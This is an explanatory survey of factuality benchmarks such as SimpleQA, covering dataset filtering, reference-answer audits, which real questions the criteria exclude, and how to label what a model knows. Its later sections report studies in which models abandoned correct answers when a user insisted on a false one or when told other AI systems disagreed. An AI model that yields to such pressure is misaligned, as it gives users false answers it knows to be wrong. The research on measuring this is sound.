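Most of the cuts that Haas and colleagues made to produce SimpleQA Verified had nothing to do with wrong answers.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions | 809 | 1,855 |
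| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |
| Resolve source conflicts, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Resolve source conflicts, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Filter again for difficulty | 73 | 1,000 |

Allowing only one question per source page limits the influence of a single writer's interests. It also means that an error on a page can affect only one question.

Haas and colleagues used a model to convert each question into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to find questions with similar meanings. They treated pairs with a similarity above 0.77 as near-duplicates. This found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, which make up 2.8% of SimpleQA. Knowing all of these dates rather than none would raise a model's score by 2.8 points, although the questions test only one kind of fact. Repeated wording can also introduce the same flaw into many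 questions. For example, "founded" could be ambiguous in many of these, because a town may exist for decades before it becomes a municipality.

The next step compared the words themselves and gave more weight to rare ones. It found eight questions about the codes of Indian transport offices and seven about episodes of *South Park*. The team reviewed these matches by hand.

Publishers' restrictions accounted for 809 removals. A website can use a robots.txt file to tell AI developers not to collect its pages for training. Many SimpleQA facts appear on only a few websites, so a developer who respects the restriction may have no other page from which a model could learn the answer.

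Haas and colleagues then balanced the dataset by reducing the share of the most common kinds of question. Dates fell from 32.8% of answers in SimpleQA to 22% in their final set, while places rose from 9.9% to 15%.

By this point, the cuts had removed 72% of the original questions. This changed what Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score represents, but the score stayed between 54.0% and 55.1% throughout.

The team then checked the reference answers against the original sources and the web-searching models. For numeric answers, a model that could run code checked whether the sources gave figures within 5% of the reference answer, and the team removed questions that failed.

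Numeric questions seem to have failed more often. Haas and colleagues later sorted 201 numeric items by how precise an answer should be. If those 201 are the numeric questions that survived this step, 44 of about 245 had failed (18%), compared with 10% of the other questions. Under the 5% margin, answers of 12 and 13 are flagged as a conflict, but answers of 10,000 and 10,400 are accepted.

### Why 12% and 3% measure different things

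Source reconciliation removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 11.9%, about four times SimpleQA's estimated error rate. Part of the gap exists because the earlier steps favoured questions that models had answered wrongly, which raises the share of label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same effect in image benchmarks.

Selection can't explain the whole gap, though. The publisher step removed 30% of the questions for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. Even if every other step had kept all the faulty questions, only about 84 of the estimated 121 would have reached reconciliation. That number rises to about 121 if the original total was 174, the top of the confidence interval. Haas and colleagues removed 145 and corrected others. Unless faulty questions were unusually rare on restricted sites, the two audits must have counted different things.

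The two teams defined faults differently. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources they could not reconcile, even though the reference answer may have been right. Wei and colleagues counted a fault only when the third trainer's answer differed from the reference answer and a review traced the mismatch to the question or its reference answer.

Several models searching the web may also read many more pages than a trainer who stops after one to three, so they can find a second answer that the trainer would miss. Some of the extra questions removed therefore probably have real faults that the 3% estimate leaves out, while others are good questions. The 12% also excludes answers that the team corrected, and the team doesn't report how many it corrected.

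When several models disagree with a reference answer, a person has to judge which is wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. Three models contradicting the reference answer are therefore much weaker evidence that it is wrong than three independent judgments would be.

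Audits of disputed reference answers find very different error rates. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. An automatic verifier then checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found the reference answer wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts reviewed 30 disputes between an automatic fact-checker and the stored labels of an older dataset, and sided with the fact-checker in 28.

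Both percentages come from disputed items, so neither is an error rate for a whole dataset. A targeted audit can produce an overall rate if it also samples undisputed items. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) did this for 508 questions that a model has to translate into database queries. Human experts judged questions from three groups.

| Group | Questions | Share with a faulty reference | Implied number |
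|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as suspicious | 73 | 54.8% | 40 |
| Examined but not flagged | 130 | 20.0% | 26 |
| No model answer rejected | 305 | 7.5% | 23 |

The estimated total is 89 faulty questions, or 17.5% of the dataset, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. More than half of them are outside the flagged group. A similar audit of SimpleQA would include questions on which the searching models and the reference answer agreed.

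### Chinese SimpleQA's machine-assisted pipeline

He and colleagues built Chinese SimpleQA, a dataset of 3,000 questions, using a language model instead of human writers to produce questions and answers from Wikipedia, the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike and other texts. A second model checked each pair against criteria close to SimpleQA's and suggested changes, and the first model tried again. This produced 10,000 pairs.

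| Stage | Removed | Left | Loss at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic verification | about 2,840 | about 7,160 | 28% |
| Difficulty filter | about 3,690 | about 3,470 | 52% |
| Human review | about 470 | about 3,000 | 14% |

Automatic verification had two parts. A model first deleted questions that broke the criteria or did not fit their topic. A second program then looked up each answer on Google and Bing and deleted the question if the results contradicted each other. The difficulty filter removed questions that five models all answered correctly, and it cut more questions than any other step.

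Human review came last, so people checked only about a third of the original pairs. Two annotators judged whether each question met the criteria, then searched for the answer separately. Each had to provide at least two supporting links. If their answers differed, a third annotator decided. He and colleagues kept a question only if the human answer fully matched the model's.

The model's answer thus serves much like the first trainer's answer in SimpleQA, except that two people check it instead of one. Requiring a match is cautious, but it discards questions even when the annotators are right and the model is wrong. Those questions may be good and only need a new answer. For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues let annotators make simple corrections, and a new annotator then approved or rejected the corrected item.

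Shared sources are a bigger risk in this pipeline than in SimpleQA's. He and colleagues name Wikipedia and Baidu Baike both as sources for the questions and as examples of the authoritative sites that annotators should use to answer them. If an article is wrong, the model can copy the error and both annotators can confirm it from the same article, so even four supporting links may not include an independent source.

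The 14% loss in human review combines broken criteria, disagreements and mismatched answers, and the difficulty filter had already changed which questions reached review, so the figure is not an error rate for the model's drafts. It also doesn't show how many errors are left. Estimating that would require checking a fresh sample of the finished questions, like the one that SimpleQA's third trainer answered.

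### A checking procedure

A builder could combine the strongest parts of these methods as follows.

1. **Save the evidence.** The writer stores the answer, the link, the sentence that supports it and a copy of the page. A link alone may later break or lead to changed text.

2. **Get a blind answer from a different source.** A second annotator answers without seeing the writer's answer or link, and must use at least one source outside the writer's website. If both pages cite the same original record, the annotator checks that record. This targets the shared errors that a simple count of domains misses.

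3. **Try to prove the answer wrong.** After answering, the annotator sees the reference answer and looks for another correct answer or a page that contradicts it. For a date or count, the annotator also searches for the neighbouring values. A program can help here: eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools.

4. **Collect two yes/no judgments.** Two people separately judge whether the question is timeless and has a single answer. The builder reviews every question that either rejects, and reports the number that both reject along with kappa.

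5. **Sort disagreements before acting on them.** A third person decides whether each one comes from a careless annotator, a grader's mistake, unclear wording or conflicting sources. Careless mistakes need no change to the question. Unclear wording needs a rewrite, and a source conflict needs a better source or removal. A new annotator answers every question that has changed.

6. **Use models to find doubtful items.** Models with web search answer all the questions, and people review the ones where a model contradicts the reference answer. The builder doesn't change an answer just because several models agree on another.

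7. **Estimate the remaining errors after the last filter.** New annotators check a random sample of the final questions, including ones that nobody has disputed, using steps 2 and 3. If about 3% are faulty, a sample of 300 gives a margin of about 2 percentage points either way, and about 1,100 are needed for a margin of 1 point. The builder publishes the number of faults, the sample size and the definition of a fault.

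8. **Keep correcting the answers.** Users need a way to challenge an answer, and each correction needs a version number so that scores remain comparable. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a similar practice called "audit-then-score", which treats the reference labels as open to revision. Corrections also have to reach any datasets built from the original. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older benchmarks in newer ones that had reused their answers, sometimes in many variants of the same question.

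## Which real questions the criteria leave out

"How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" has a clear answer on any given day, but SimpleQA's rules exclude it because the number can go up. Studies of search and chatbot logs give a rough idea of how many ordinary questions fail the rules for this or other reasons, but they cover different populations and define their categories differently, so their percentages can't simply be added.

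### How often people ask chatbots for facts

Many messages to chatbots don't ask for information. *WildSEEK* (2026) used a classifier to sort more than 1.8 million prompts from public chat logs by purpose. Information-seeking was the largest category in every log except WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT exchanges, and its share ranged from 42% to 74%. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that information lookup in WildChat fell from 32.2% to 16.6% of use over the period studied, while text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3%.

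People seeking information often want something other than a fact. *WaLLM* (2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that received mostly information-seeking queries (over 90%). In their first session, 76% of the users who typed their own queries asked factual questions. But when users picked from shared lists of questions, the most popular choices were non-factual, such as "How can we provide emotional care for our parents in their old age?"

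*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a check of 50 chatbot conversations, mostly about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 of the responses contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. The sample is small, but it suggests that errors can be common even when few of the questions are factual.

### Questions with more than one answer

The best evidence on ambiguity comes from a dataset by Min and colleagues, made up of questions that people typed into Google before January 2018. They found more than one answer for 51% of the questions in the development set. The share was 56% in the test set, which contains extra difficult questions, and 47% in the training set, where a single worker looked for answers to each question and probably missed some.

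Kwiatkowski's annotators had found a short answer to each of these queries on a Wikipedia page. Even in this filtered set, about half the queries fail the single-answer rule as users typed them.

The share may be higher in chatbot logs. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label 500 queries from WildChat. The model labeled 75% of them as having more than one valid answer (288 with a countable number and 89 with infinitely many). It also labeled more than 75% of the 500 as lacking the detail needed for a concrete answer. The sample was not limited to factual questions, so the share with more than one valid answer is not directly comparable with Min's 51%.

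### Questions that depend on time or place

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimated that about 16.5% of the same Google queries have answers that depend on when or where someone asks, with around 15% depending on when. Many of the time-dependent answers had replaced one that had been correct for about a year, as happens with annual awards and television seasons.

The share of questions whose answers depend on time varies widely by source. Annotators judged the answer to be time-dependent for 11.1% of Google queries answered in a Wikipedia paragraph and 41.6% of those answered in a table. The share was 13.6% for MS MARCO, which uses Bing searches, and 29.9% for WebQuestions. Annotators chose "maybe" for 26.4% of the MS MARCO cases, so its true share could be well above 13.6%.

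Questions whose answers depend on place are harder to count because earlier annotators often rejected them as ambiguous. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States, and an annotator who doesn't know where the user lives can't choose between them. To get enough examples, Zhang and Choi deleted place names from queries that contained them. The resulting questions are useful for testing, but they can't show how often people leave the place out. About 4.4% of the Google queries state a place that the answer depends on.

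Mutable questions may be much more common in conversations with chatbots than in older datasets, where a classifier built by Pletenev and colleagues found an average of about 10%. They report that most of the user questions they first collected for EverGreenQA were mutable, which is why they added generated timeless ones, but they give no exact share. The user questions came from internal testing before a public release, and the team had tried to widen the range of topics, so the mix may differ from what the public would ask. Their labeling guidelines also describe most questions as timeless, which is hard to reconcile with their report that most were mutable.

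Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, studied 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The answers to 46% of the questions could change, for example when a company releases an app or a regulator makes a decision.

### False premises and conflicting sources

*CREPE* (2022) found false premises in 25% of questions from online forums. Premises in the Google queries are mostly true, according to the paper, so a single rate for "real questions" would be misleading. People may turn to forums more often when something puzzles them, sometimes because they have misunderstood it. A question with a false premise can be answered well by correcting the premise, but there is no name or date for a dataset to store as the answer.

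The criteria also leave out questions on which sources disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) took 1,510 questions that Min's workers had judged unambiguous and gave annotators the top ten Google results for each. For 25% of the questions, the results supported at least two different answers, and for 10% they supported at least three. For example, the pages Google returned for a question about when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out suggested 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

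Reliable sources probably disagree on fewer than 25% of questions. Liu and colleagues counted any page in the top ten, however unreliable, and any difference between answers, even when they didn't contradict each other. Only one annotator judged each question, and a check of 50 questions by one of the researchers gave a kappa of 0.62. Results conflicted for about 20% of "who" questions and almost 40% of "how" questions, many of which have no short answer anyway.

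### Lists and explanations

The share of queries that need a list or an explanation is less certain. Kwiatkowski's annotators rejected 14% of the Google queries and found a short answer for 36%. The other 50% were acceptable but had no short answer on the page provided. Some of these needed an explanation or a long list, but others had a short answer on a different page, so the share that needed a list or an explanation is at most 50%.

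Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that many real questions call for lists, though they don't measure how common such questions are. A traveler may want to know which direct routes an airline has launched since 2022, and a doctor may want to know which drugs regulators approved for a condition in a given period. *WildSEEK* doesn't report what share of questions overall ask for explanations, but it finds that in several sensitive subject areas people ask questions that call for interpretation and judgment as well as facts.

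### One hundred queries

The table combines the figures for Google queries into a rough calculation. It starts with 100 queries and applies the criteria to them as typed.

| Requirement | Assumption | Queries left |
|---|---|---|
| The query makes sense to an annotator | 14 fail, as in Natural Questions | 86 |
| It has a short answer | 36 of the original 100 do, as in Natural Questions | 36 |
| It has only one answer | 49% do, from Min and colleagues | 18 |
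| The answer won't change | 11% fail, from Zhang and Choi | 16 |
| Good sources agree | 12.5% fail, half the rate from Liu and colleagues | 14 |
| At least one of four model responses is wrong | One-third pass | 5 |

The table has no row for false premises because they are rare in these queries. The 11% for changing answers is the rate for answers found in paragraphs. It may be too high at this stage, because the previous step already removed the many time-dependent questions for which Min's workers listed several dated answers.

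The last two assumptions are guesses, and the one about difficulty matters more. GPT-4 answered about 80% of Natural Questions correctly. If four models with that accuracy always failed on the same questions, a fifth of the 14 questions would pass, or about 3, but if they failed independently, 59% would pass, or about 8.

If a writer reworded the 18 queries that have several answers, choosing one meaning for each, about 9 of the original 100 queries would meet the criteria instead of 5. A hundred chatbot messages would probably yield fewer usable questions than a hundred searches, because users aren't seeking information in at least a quarter of the messages in the logs that *WildSEEK* covers.

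The calculation shows how seldom people type a question that would meet SimpleQA's criteria. It doesn't describe how SimpleQA's writers built the dataset, since they composed their questions from web pages. The rules about the form of the answer account for most of the exclusions, leaving 14 queries before the difficulty filter is applied.

### What SimpleQA contains instead

Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify SimpleQA's answers by type:

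| Type of answer | Share of SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Date | 32.8% |
| Person | 24.1% |
| Number | 15.3% |
| Place | 9.9% |
| Other | 18.0% |

Dates and people make up 57% of the answers. Both fit the criteria well, so a writer who needed acceptable questions quickly had good reason to write questions about them.

The difficulty rule then pushed writers towards obscure facts, because models already knew the famous dates and names. One question asks for the day, month and year Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold. Another asks for the full name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Haas and colleagues describe most of the dataset as "tail" knowledge, meaning facts that few people look up and few pages mention.

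The questions cover the subjects of an encyclopedia, probably because their writers relied heavily on Wikipedia. The largest categories are science and technology (858 questions), politics (709) and art (550). By contrast, medicine and health was the largest subject among the Japanese questions that Niwa and colleagues studied, with 24 of 85. Users of the WhatsApp chatbot also asked it to check medical information and plan their meals.

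### Datasets that stay closer to use

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then narrowed them down in several steps:

1. They chose the least frequent topics among the eligible questions, because the popular ones tended to be too easy.
2. Language models removed questions that broke the rules on single, stable answers.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the rest with the help of web search, and a question stayed only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported its answer.
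4. Five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answered without search, and a question stayed only if all five disagreed with Gemini's answer.
5. Human annotators checked what was left.

The resulting questions still look like searches. One is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Someone plausibly wanted to know that, which is less clear for the question about Comrie's marriage. But the first and fourth steps select unusual questions, and the second removes most of the kinds discussed above. The dataset therefore covers topics users care about, but not in proportion to how often they ask about them, so its accuracy scores don't estimate how often a model answers users correctly.

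ListQA drops the requirement for a single fact. Its grading program pairs each item in a model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, and a language model judges each pair. Items without a partner count as wrong. One question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for an MTV choreography award between 2010 and 2024 with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The reference list has three songs. If a model lists four and two are right, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 score is 0.57, whereas a grader that required the full answer would give it zero.

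The best model that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested without extended reasoning scored below 37%. Scores rose sharply when models received the relevant Wikipedia page, so the main difficulty was recalling the items, not arranging them. The reference answers remained reliable with lists allowed, as an audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7%). Although ListQA restores a common form of answer, its questions are still not the ones people ask. Annotators wrote them from Wikipedia tables, and few people would ask about Mars's choreography nominations in those terms.

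Niwa and colleagues' dataset, JSFactCheckBench, keeps questions whose answers can change by fixing the date of the judgment instead of rewriting the question. The team collected two responses to each of its 85 questions from a pool of eleven language models and split them into 1,913 claims. Annotators then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence at a stated time. One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. A model had claimed that there is normally a fee, and the annotators labeled this claim refuted as of 15 February 2026. If Japan introduces a charge later, the label will still be correct for that date.

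Annotators also recorded whether each claim answered the question or just added detail. Only 25% of the claims were direct answers, so a response's overall error rate mostly reflects the added details. The six models tested as fact-checkers judged the direct answers less accurately than the added details.

This approach is expensive, with labels costing roughly $14,000, or about $7.50 per claim and $170 per question. Even then, annotators could not settle 29% of the claims from the sources they had. The questions are unrepresentative too, because they all concern misinformation. The dataset also tests whether a model can check a claim against web pages, which is a different skill from recalling a fact. Still, it shows that designers can include mutable questions and long responses if they are willing to pay for many more judgments.

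### Reading a narrow score narrowly

Wei and colleagues name SimpleQA's restriction to short queries with one verifiable answer as its main limitation, and present the benchmark as a measure of "one dimension of factuality". On this view, a narrow test is legitimate if people interpret its scores narrowly. A model that scores 40% can recall about 40% of a set of mostly obscure facts, but it doesn't necessarily get 60% of users' questions wrong, since many of those are easier and many have no single right answer.

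This is a good defense of the dataset, but it doesn't cover everyone who uses the scores. A headline figure for "factuality" is easy to read more broadly, and results from the FACTS Leaderboard show how misleading that can be. On FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. On FACTS Search, where models could look things up, Gemini scored 63.9% and Claude 73.2%. Someone who relied on the closed-book scores to choose between the two for use with web search would pick the weaker model.

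## Labelling what a model knows with these questions

A score gives a model's accuracy on a whole dataset. A developer who wants a model to answer what it knows and abstain on the rest needs a knowledge label for each question. The label applies to one model only, and the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model the question several times, say ten, in separate conversations and without search. The temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, has to be above zero, or the responses will be nearly identical.
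2. Grade each response against the reference answer.
3. Divide the number of correct responses by the total number of responses.
4. Compare this share with a threshold, such as one-half.
5. Attach the label "known" if the share reaches the threshold and "unknown" if it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award ten times. It gives the correct answer, Michio Sugeno, seven times, another name twice and "I don't know" once. Its share of correct answers is 70%, so the question is labelled known at a threshold of 50% and unknown at 80%.

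The right threshold depends on how the labels will be used. A low threshold labels facts as known even when the model recalls them only occasionally, so a model trained on the labels will attempt those questions and often be wrong. A high threshold teaches the model to withhold answers that it would usually get right. A developer who has chosen a penalty *p* for wrong answers can set the threshold at *p* / (1 + *p*), above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

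Abstentions complicate the third step. If a model answers correctly four times, answers incorrectly once and declines five times, it is right in 40% of its responses but 80% of its attempts. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of Bang and colleagues' questions, so most of a dataset would get the label "unknown" for this model, regardless of what it had stored. Telling the model to give its best guess reduces this problem.

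### How many answers to sample

Ten responses give only a rough estimate of how often a model is right. Suppose its true accuracy on a question is 0.6 and the threshold is five correct out of ten. The question should get the label "known", but the chance of four or fewer correct responses is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(10 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 4, which is about 0.166.

About 17% of such questions therefore get the label "unknown". The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies, and for 30 samples with a threshold of 15.

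| True accuracy on the question | "Unknown" with 10 samples | "Unknown" with 30 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 16.6% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 42.8% |
| 40% | 63.3% | 82.5% |
| 30% | 85.0% | 98.3% |

Extra samples help most when the true accuracy is some distance from the threshold. When it is very close, the label is nearly random at either sample size. A developer can save computation by taking ten samples for every question and twenty more only when three to seven of the ten are correct.

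Changing the threshold only changes which questions get doubtful labels. If "known" requires 30 correct responses out of 30, a question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time is labelled "known" in only 21% of labelling runs (0.95^30).

### Four categories instead of two

With a binary label, a fact that the model recalls 51% of the time gets the same label as one it always recalls. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used four categories instead. They tested PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with four solved examples of the same kind of question. They wrote ten prompts per question, each with different random examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy response, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, and 16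 responses sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example and reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy responses are correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some greedy responses are correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | No greedy response is correct, but at least one sampled response is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
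| Unknown | None of the 170 responses is correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The categories predicted later performance well. After further training on other questions, the model answered 98.0% of the highly known test questions correctly, 67.6% of the maybe known, 14.1% of the weakly known and 1.8% of the unknown.

Using ten prompts matters because the examples in a prompt affect the answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer prompts, the model later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly. This is partly because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a fact that the model rarely produces. If a model produces a fact in 5% of sampled responses and the responses are independent, all 16 responses to one prompt will miss it 44% of the time, but the 160 responses to ten prompts will almost always include it.

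An alternative to sampling that needs less computation is to give the model the reference answer and measure the probability it assigns to that answer being true. When the two methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, the model later correctly answered more of the questions marked by the alternative than of those marked by sampling. This preliminary comparison favours sampling, which took 170 responses per question, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

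The rule for "weakly known" lets in lucky guesses. If a model with no information about Scott McGrew answers "journalist" 2% of the time, it has a 96% chance of giving that answer at least once in 160 tries. The category therefore probably mixes weakly learned facts with lucky guesses, especially for questions with few plausible answers.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same categories but keeps only the highly known and unknown questions, which cleanly separates facts that a model has from facts that it lacks. Doing the same in Gekhman's dataset would discard 40% of the questions, including the ones on which a model most needs to judge its own reliability.

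### What ambiguous and outdated questions do to labels

Suppose a model knows that Barack and Michelle Obama met in Chicago, at the law firm Sidley & Austin. When asked where they met, it names the city half the time and the firm the other half. Every response is right, but if the dataset stores only "Chicago", only about 50% are marked correct. With ten samples, the question then has a 38% chance of being labelled "unknown" (see the table above).

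Extra samples reduce random error, but they can also make a faulty question more likely to produce the wrong label. If the model names the firm 70% of the time, only 30% of its responses match the reference answer, so ten samples produce the wrong label 85% of the time and thirty samples 98% of the time.

Measuring how often the responses agree, without a reference answer, doesn't help because an even split between "Chicago" and "Sidley Austin" looks the same as an even split between two guesses. The four categories don't solve the problem either, because the question counts as weakly known if the greedy response is always the firm and a sampled response occasionally names the city. Asking "In which city did they meet?" fixes all of these labels.

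Gekhman's example of an unknown fact has a similar flaw. The reference answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota, but Kansas, Nebraska and North Dakota also have places called Benedict. The responses printed in the paper name other states, so the model may well have been guessing. But because the grading required an exact match, even "Minnesota" would have counted as wrong.

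An outdated reference answer can reverse a label. Pletenev and colleagues found that TriviaQA has a question about the current Attorney General for England and Wales, with Dominic Grieve as the reference answer. Grieve left office in 2014, and in 2025 the correct answer was Richard Hermer. A model that named Hermer ten times out of ten would get the label "unknown", while an older model that named Grieve would get "known".

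Updating the reference answer corrects the label, but the label can change again even if the model doesn't. If the question asks who held the office in 2012, the answer and the label both stay valid as long as the model's parameters don't change.

An audit in *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) gives some idea of how common such faults are. Two of its authors reviewed 690 items from four older datasets, each consisting of a question, a reference answer, two paraphrases and some false answers. After corrections, 457 items passed. The pass rate was 84% for Natural Questions, 78% for EntityQuestions (the source of Gekhman's questions), 73% for TriviaQA and 43% for PopQA. An item could also fail because of a machine-written paraphrase or false answer, so these figures don't give error rates for the original questions.

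Before discussing their judgments, the two reviewers agreed on whether a question had a single, unambiguous answer for 77% of the items, but their kappa was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One reviewer may have accepted nearly every question while the other objected to about a fifth.

A question was labelled "known" for a model only if the model correctly answered both the original and a paraphrase. Questions that passed the audit met this standard more often than those that failed, by 6 percentage points across eight small models and 21 points across six larger ones. Faulty questions would produce this difference, but the questions that passed may also have been about easier facts.

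### When the wording or the conversation changes

A label from a clean question still describes how a model responds to a particular prompt. The next two studies started with facts their models had given correctly, then changed the conditions.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, built a dataset of 2,000 questions from SimpleQA and two older sources. A language model rewrote the questions so that each had one answer that would not change. For example, "Who is the CEO?" would become "Who was the CEO of [company] in 2015?" They kept a question only if the model was confident that the original answer remained valid.

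In a pilot test, Xu and colleagues chose 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They told the model that several other AI systems had answered, and listed the same wrong answer from each. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. On a question about a Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, for instance, it changed its answer from Marcelo Viana to Jacob Palis.

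In the main experiments on the same model, accuracy fell much less. Even when all the other systems gave the wrong answer, accuracy was 62% on the facts Xu and colleagues expected to be fragile and 81% on those they expected to be robust. The 33.8% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to how often such pressure succeeds in general.

To predict which facts were fragile, they asked about related facts. Each question had about eight "neighbours", which were yes/no or multiple-choice questions about the correct answer. If *p*₀ is the share of correct responses to the main question and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares for its *m* neighbours, the score is

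*S* = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

A model scores 0.69 if it always answers the main question correctly and answers the three neighbours correctly 90%, 90% and 40% of the time. If it always gets one neighbour wrong, it scores 0.

One question asks in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began. A model always answered "Belfast", but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When given the information that another stop on the line, Burnham Junction, is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction. A label based only on the main question would have missed the model's error about Belfast's county.

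The table shows accuracy under pressure from other systems' responses. It covers only questions that each model had always answered correctly, and compares the 35% with the lowest neighbour scores to the 35% with the highest.

| Model | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 77.3% | 88.1% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 71.4% | 81.3% |

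The neighbour score separates the groups by 10 to 12 points in every model. Some of this gap may reflect fame, because the high-scoring questions were generally about better-known subjects. Yes/no neighbours are also easy to guess, so a high score is weaker evidence than it looks.

Dutta and colleagues counted a question as known only if the model correctly answered two differently worded versions of it. Across eight small models, the share of the 1,500 questions that passed ranged from 1.5% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 20.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. A question can fail because the model lacks the fact or because one wording leads it to a wrong answer, so these low shares don't show how much the wording matters.

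A follow-up test measured this more directly, using 115 pairs of a model and a question, all of which had passed. The models answered correctly in 108 cases when the team repeated the original question and in 101 when it used a new paraphrase. About 12% of the "known" labels therefore failed on a new wording, but about 6% also failed on the original one. The temperature was zero, so random word choice can't explain the failures on the original wording. However, the team could not reproduce every detail of the earlier requests, and small differences in format may have mattered. The 115 pairs may also have involved weaker knowledge than usual, because the models had abandoned all of these answers under pressure in another part of the study.

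In that part, a user contradicted the model, asserted a specific false answer, repeated it and finally appealed to authority. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer for 300 of the 313 facts it had shown it knew. One was the city where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. The model first said Sarajevo, then changed to Belgrade under pressure. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

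This pattern was common for that model. It answered 24 of the 300 questions correctly when the conversation continued and 267 in a new one. The two conditions' prompts also differed in wording, so the team ran a smaller test on 46 cases using the same final prompt. The model was right in 16 cases after the full conversation and in 42 after a neutral one. The corresponding differences for a Qwen and a DeepSeek model were not statistically significant.

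Llama could therefore still recall most of the facts it had abandoned. The original label was right about what the model could recall in a fresh conversation, and wrong only as a prediction of what it would say after an argument. Larger models kept their answers much more often. On a separate set of questions, six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters adopted the false answer for 4% to 22% of the facts they knew.

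A developer can account for wording in the labelling procedure with fairly little extra work, by spreading the samples over several paraphrases instead of repeating one prompt. The developer has to check each paraphrase like a new question to make sure it keeps the same single answer. Testing resistance to pressure is harder to standardise because the results can depend on the script. When Dutta and colleagues replaced their script with twelve others, the average rate at which three models gave in fell by 13 to 29 points.

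### Whether timelessness predicts what a model knows

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a developer might hope to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. Pletenev and colleagues tested whether knowing if a question is timeless helps with this prediction. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered a question correctly, each using one of five standard measures of the model's uncertainty. They then added a second input, their EG-E5 classifier's estimate of the probability that the question was timeless.

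The test covered six datasets and three performance measures, for 18 comparisons in total. In 16 of them, the best result came from a method that used timelessness, either alone or with an uncertainty measure. Pletenev and colleagues conclude that timelessness consistently improves such predictions.

The detailed results are much weaker than that count suggests. One of the three measures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and timelessness alone scored between 0.47 and 0.52, so it was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

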